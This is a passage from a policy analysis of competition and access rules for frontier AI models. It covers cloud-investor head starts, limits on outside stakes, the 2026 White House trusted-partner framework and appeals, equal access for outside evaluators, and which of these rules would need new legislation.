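Separation would have prevented Microsoft from owning part of OpenAI, but the two companies could still have agreed on a head start for Azure. Narechania and Sitaraman would therefore combine separation with equal-access rules. They also suggest a common interface across providers, which would make a head start less valuable because customers could easily move a project once their preferred cloud had the model. In the Glasswing case, Amazon, Google and Microsoft would no longer have been shareholders under separation, but they would still have been on the list because of their software.

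The strongest objection to a cap on outside stakes is that it would restrict funding for Google's challengers but not for Google, which can pay for Gemini from its own profits. In *Antitrust at a Crossroads*, the industry group ACT asks policymakers to protect smaller rivals' access to capital.

Full separation would also apply to Google, but it would cut Gemini off from the cloud business that helps support it. A cap of 5 percent, the threshold in the US cable rules, would have required Amazon and Google to sell Anthropic shares worth roughly $200 billion at the listing price.

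The two leading challengers no longer depend on a few cloud providers, since Anthropic can sell shares to the public and OpenAI has raised money from other investors such as SoftBank. This is a good answer to the objection for Anthropic and OpenAI today, but it does not help a new developer with no revenue. A cap that applied only once a developer had substantial sales would reduce this problem, although by then the investor might already have the rights it wanted.

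### Published criteria and appeals

The US government now has a role in choosing who gets restricted models. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, created a voluntary process for models with advanced cybersecurity abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test. Developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before other partners get it, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get the model early. The order rules out compulsory licensing and creates no right enforceable in court, so an excluded company could not use it to appeal.

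Accounts differ on how voluntary the process is. ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that in July, people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was dictating which companies got access, while a White House official denied that the administration approved releases.

Officials finished the detailed framework in August but had not published it by mid-October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reports that companies badly wanted trusted-partner status but did not know how the programme worked. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the largest developers had read the framework but most open-source developers had not. A coalition of groups from the left and right has asked the White House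 to publish the framework.

The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* proposes mandatory disclosure, court review and giving Congress the power to overrule restrictions. It warns that, under secret rules, an administration could give one party's national committee early access before an election and deny it to the other's. The right-leaning AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* also criticizes secrecy, describing "standards devised in secret and enforced through discretionary executive power".

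The same safeguards could apply to a developer's own choices. A refused applicant would get written reasons and could ask an independent reviewer, cleared to see the security evidence, to reconsider within a few weeks. If Anthropic had published its criteria in April, outsiders could have compared the shareholders on its list with excluded companies such as Meta and Oracle. This would probably have changed few names on the list. A small startup would still fail a test based on how many people an attack could harm, and a fair reviewer would have to uphold the refusal. The rule would not affect Azure's head start, because OpenAI sells those products to ordinary customers.

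The main objection is that every additional member makes a leak more likely. If each member had a 0.5 percent chance per year of letting an attacker use the model, and the risks were independent, the yearly chance of at least one such incident would be 22 percent with 50 members and 63 percent with 200. Detailed criteria could also help a malicious applicant write a convincing application.

These risks justify keeping some criteria vague and letting the reviewer see evidence in private, but not eliminating review, because an appeal can correct a bad choice without making the list longer. A reviewer could also offer an applicant a safer form of access, such as Anthropic's Claude Security. The developer can cut off a member that misuses the model, though this may come too late to prevent the harm.

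Stricter antitrust rules could also discourage useful cooperation. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that US developers are not working together to stop foreign competitors from copying their models' abilities. Clear advance guidance would help both these developers and the companies outside any such collaboration.

### Equal access for outside evaluators

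The case for outside checks has official support in the US. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) bases its recommendations on the principle of "trust but verify". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the public should not have to trust institutions about important AI outputs without verifiable evidence.

An equal-access rule would go further than either principle. Whenever a developer gave an investor or commercial partner access to a model, it would have to give at least one outside evaluator the same depth of access, no later than the partner, and the right to publish its findings. Current voluntary arrangements do not guarantee this.

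Under this rule, evaluators could examine any internal OpenAI models that Microsoft has the right to use. The rule would also have guaranteed an outside test of Mythos Preview when the first partners began using it. But it would not shorten Azure's head start or change the list of Glasswing members.

Giving evaluators their own copies of the weights would create more targets for thieves. Evaluators could instead work on the developer's servers, as METR's staff do at Anthropic. Finding enough people would be harder, because evaluators are small organisations, several developers release new models every few months, and few outsiders could make full use of access as broad as Microsoft's. A developer might also respond by giving its investors less access, which would reduce preferential access but could make investors less willing to pay.

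### Which rules need a new law?

| Rule | Existing power or voluntary route | What would need new law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice of stakes and side letters | The FTC can demand contracts for a study | A permanent duty covering non-voting shares |
| Time limits | Business review letters; lawsuits over individual contracts; companies can shorten their own terms | A general limit |
| Non-discrimination | Court remedies; possibly an FTC rule; developers can promise equal terms | A clear duty covering all developers |
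| Information barriers | Settlements in merger and antitrust cases; partnership contracts | A duty where no authority has brought a case |
| Caps or separation | Lawsuits over individual stakes | A general cap or separation |
| Criteria and appeals | The White House can publish its framework; developers can set up their own reviews | A guaranteed right to go to court |
| Equal evaluator access | The European Commission can demand access to models on the EU market; developers can grant access by contract | A guaranteed right for independent evaluators |

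Ramzanali and Rajan prefer to create the non-discrimination duty through legislation. They expect an FTC rule to be challenged in court, and antitrust suits would have to target one developer at a time. In Europe, the Digital Markets Act already prohibits much of this conduct on other platforms, but the European Commission decided not to extend it to generative AI services, according to a May 2026 article for Brookings.

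US authorities seem unlikely to act soon. The FTC says it is "very carefully monitoring" the inputs to AI, according to Law360's *FTC Focus* (2026), but it has brought no case over the partnerships. Congress has a bipartisan draft bill, the Great American AI Act, and a blueprint for federal rules that OpenAI published in June. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines the blueprint provision by provision. Lawmakers could add access rules to a bill like the Great American AI Act.

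Voluntary commitments would be faster. OpenAI and Microsoft could publish the length of Azure's head start at any time, and Anthropic could let an independent reviewer hear appeals. But Ramzanali and Rajan doubt that companies will accept real limits without political pressure, and note that self-regulating industries often fail to uncover violations.
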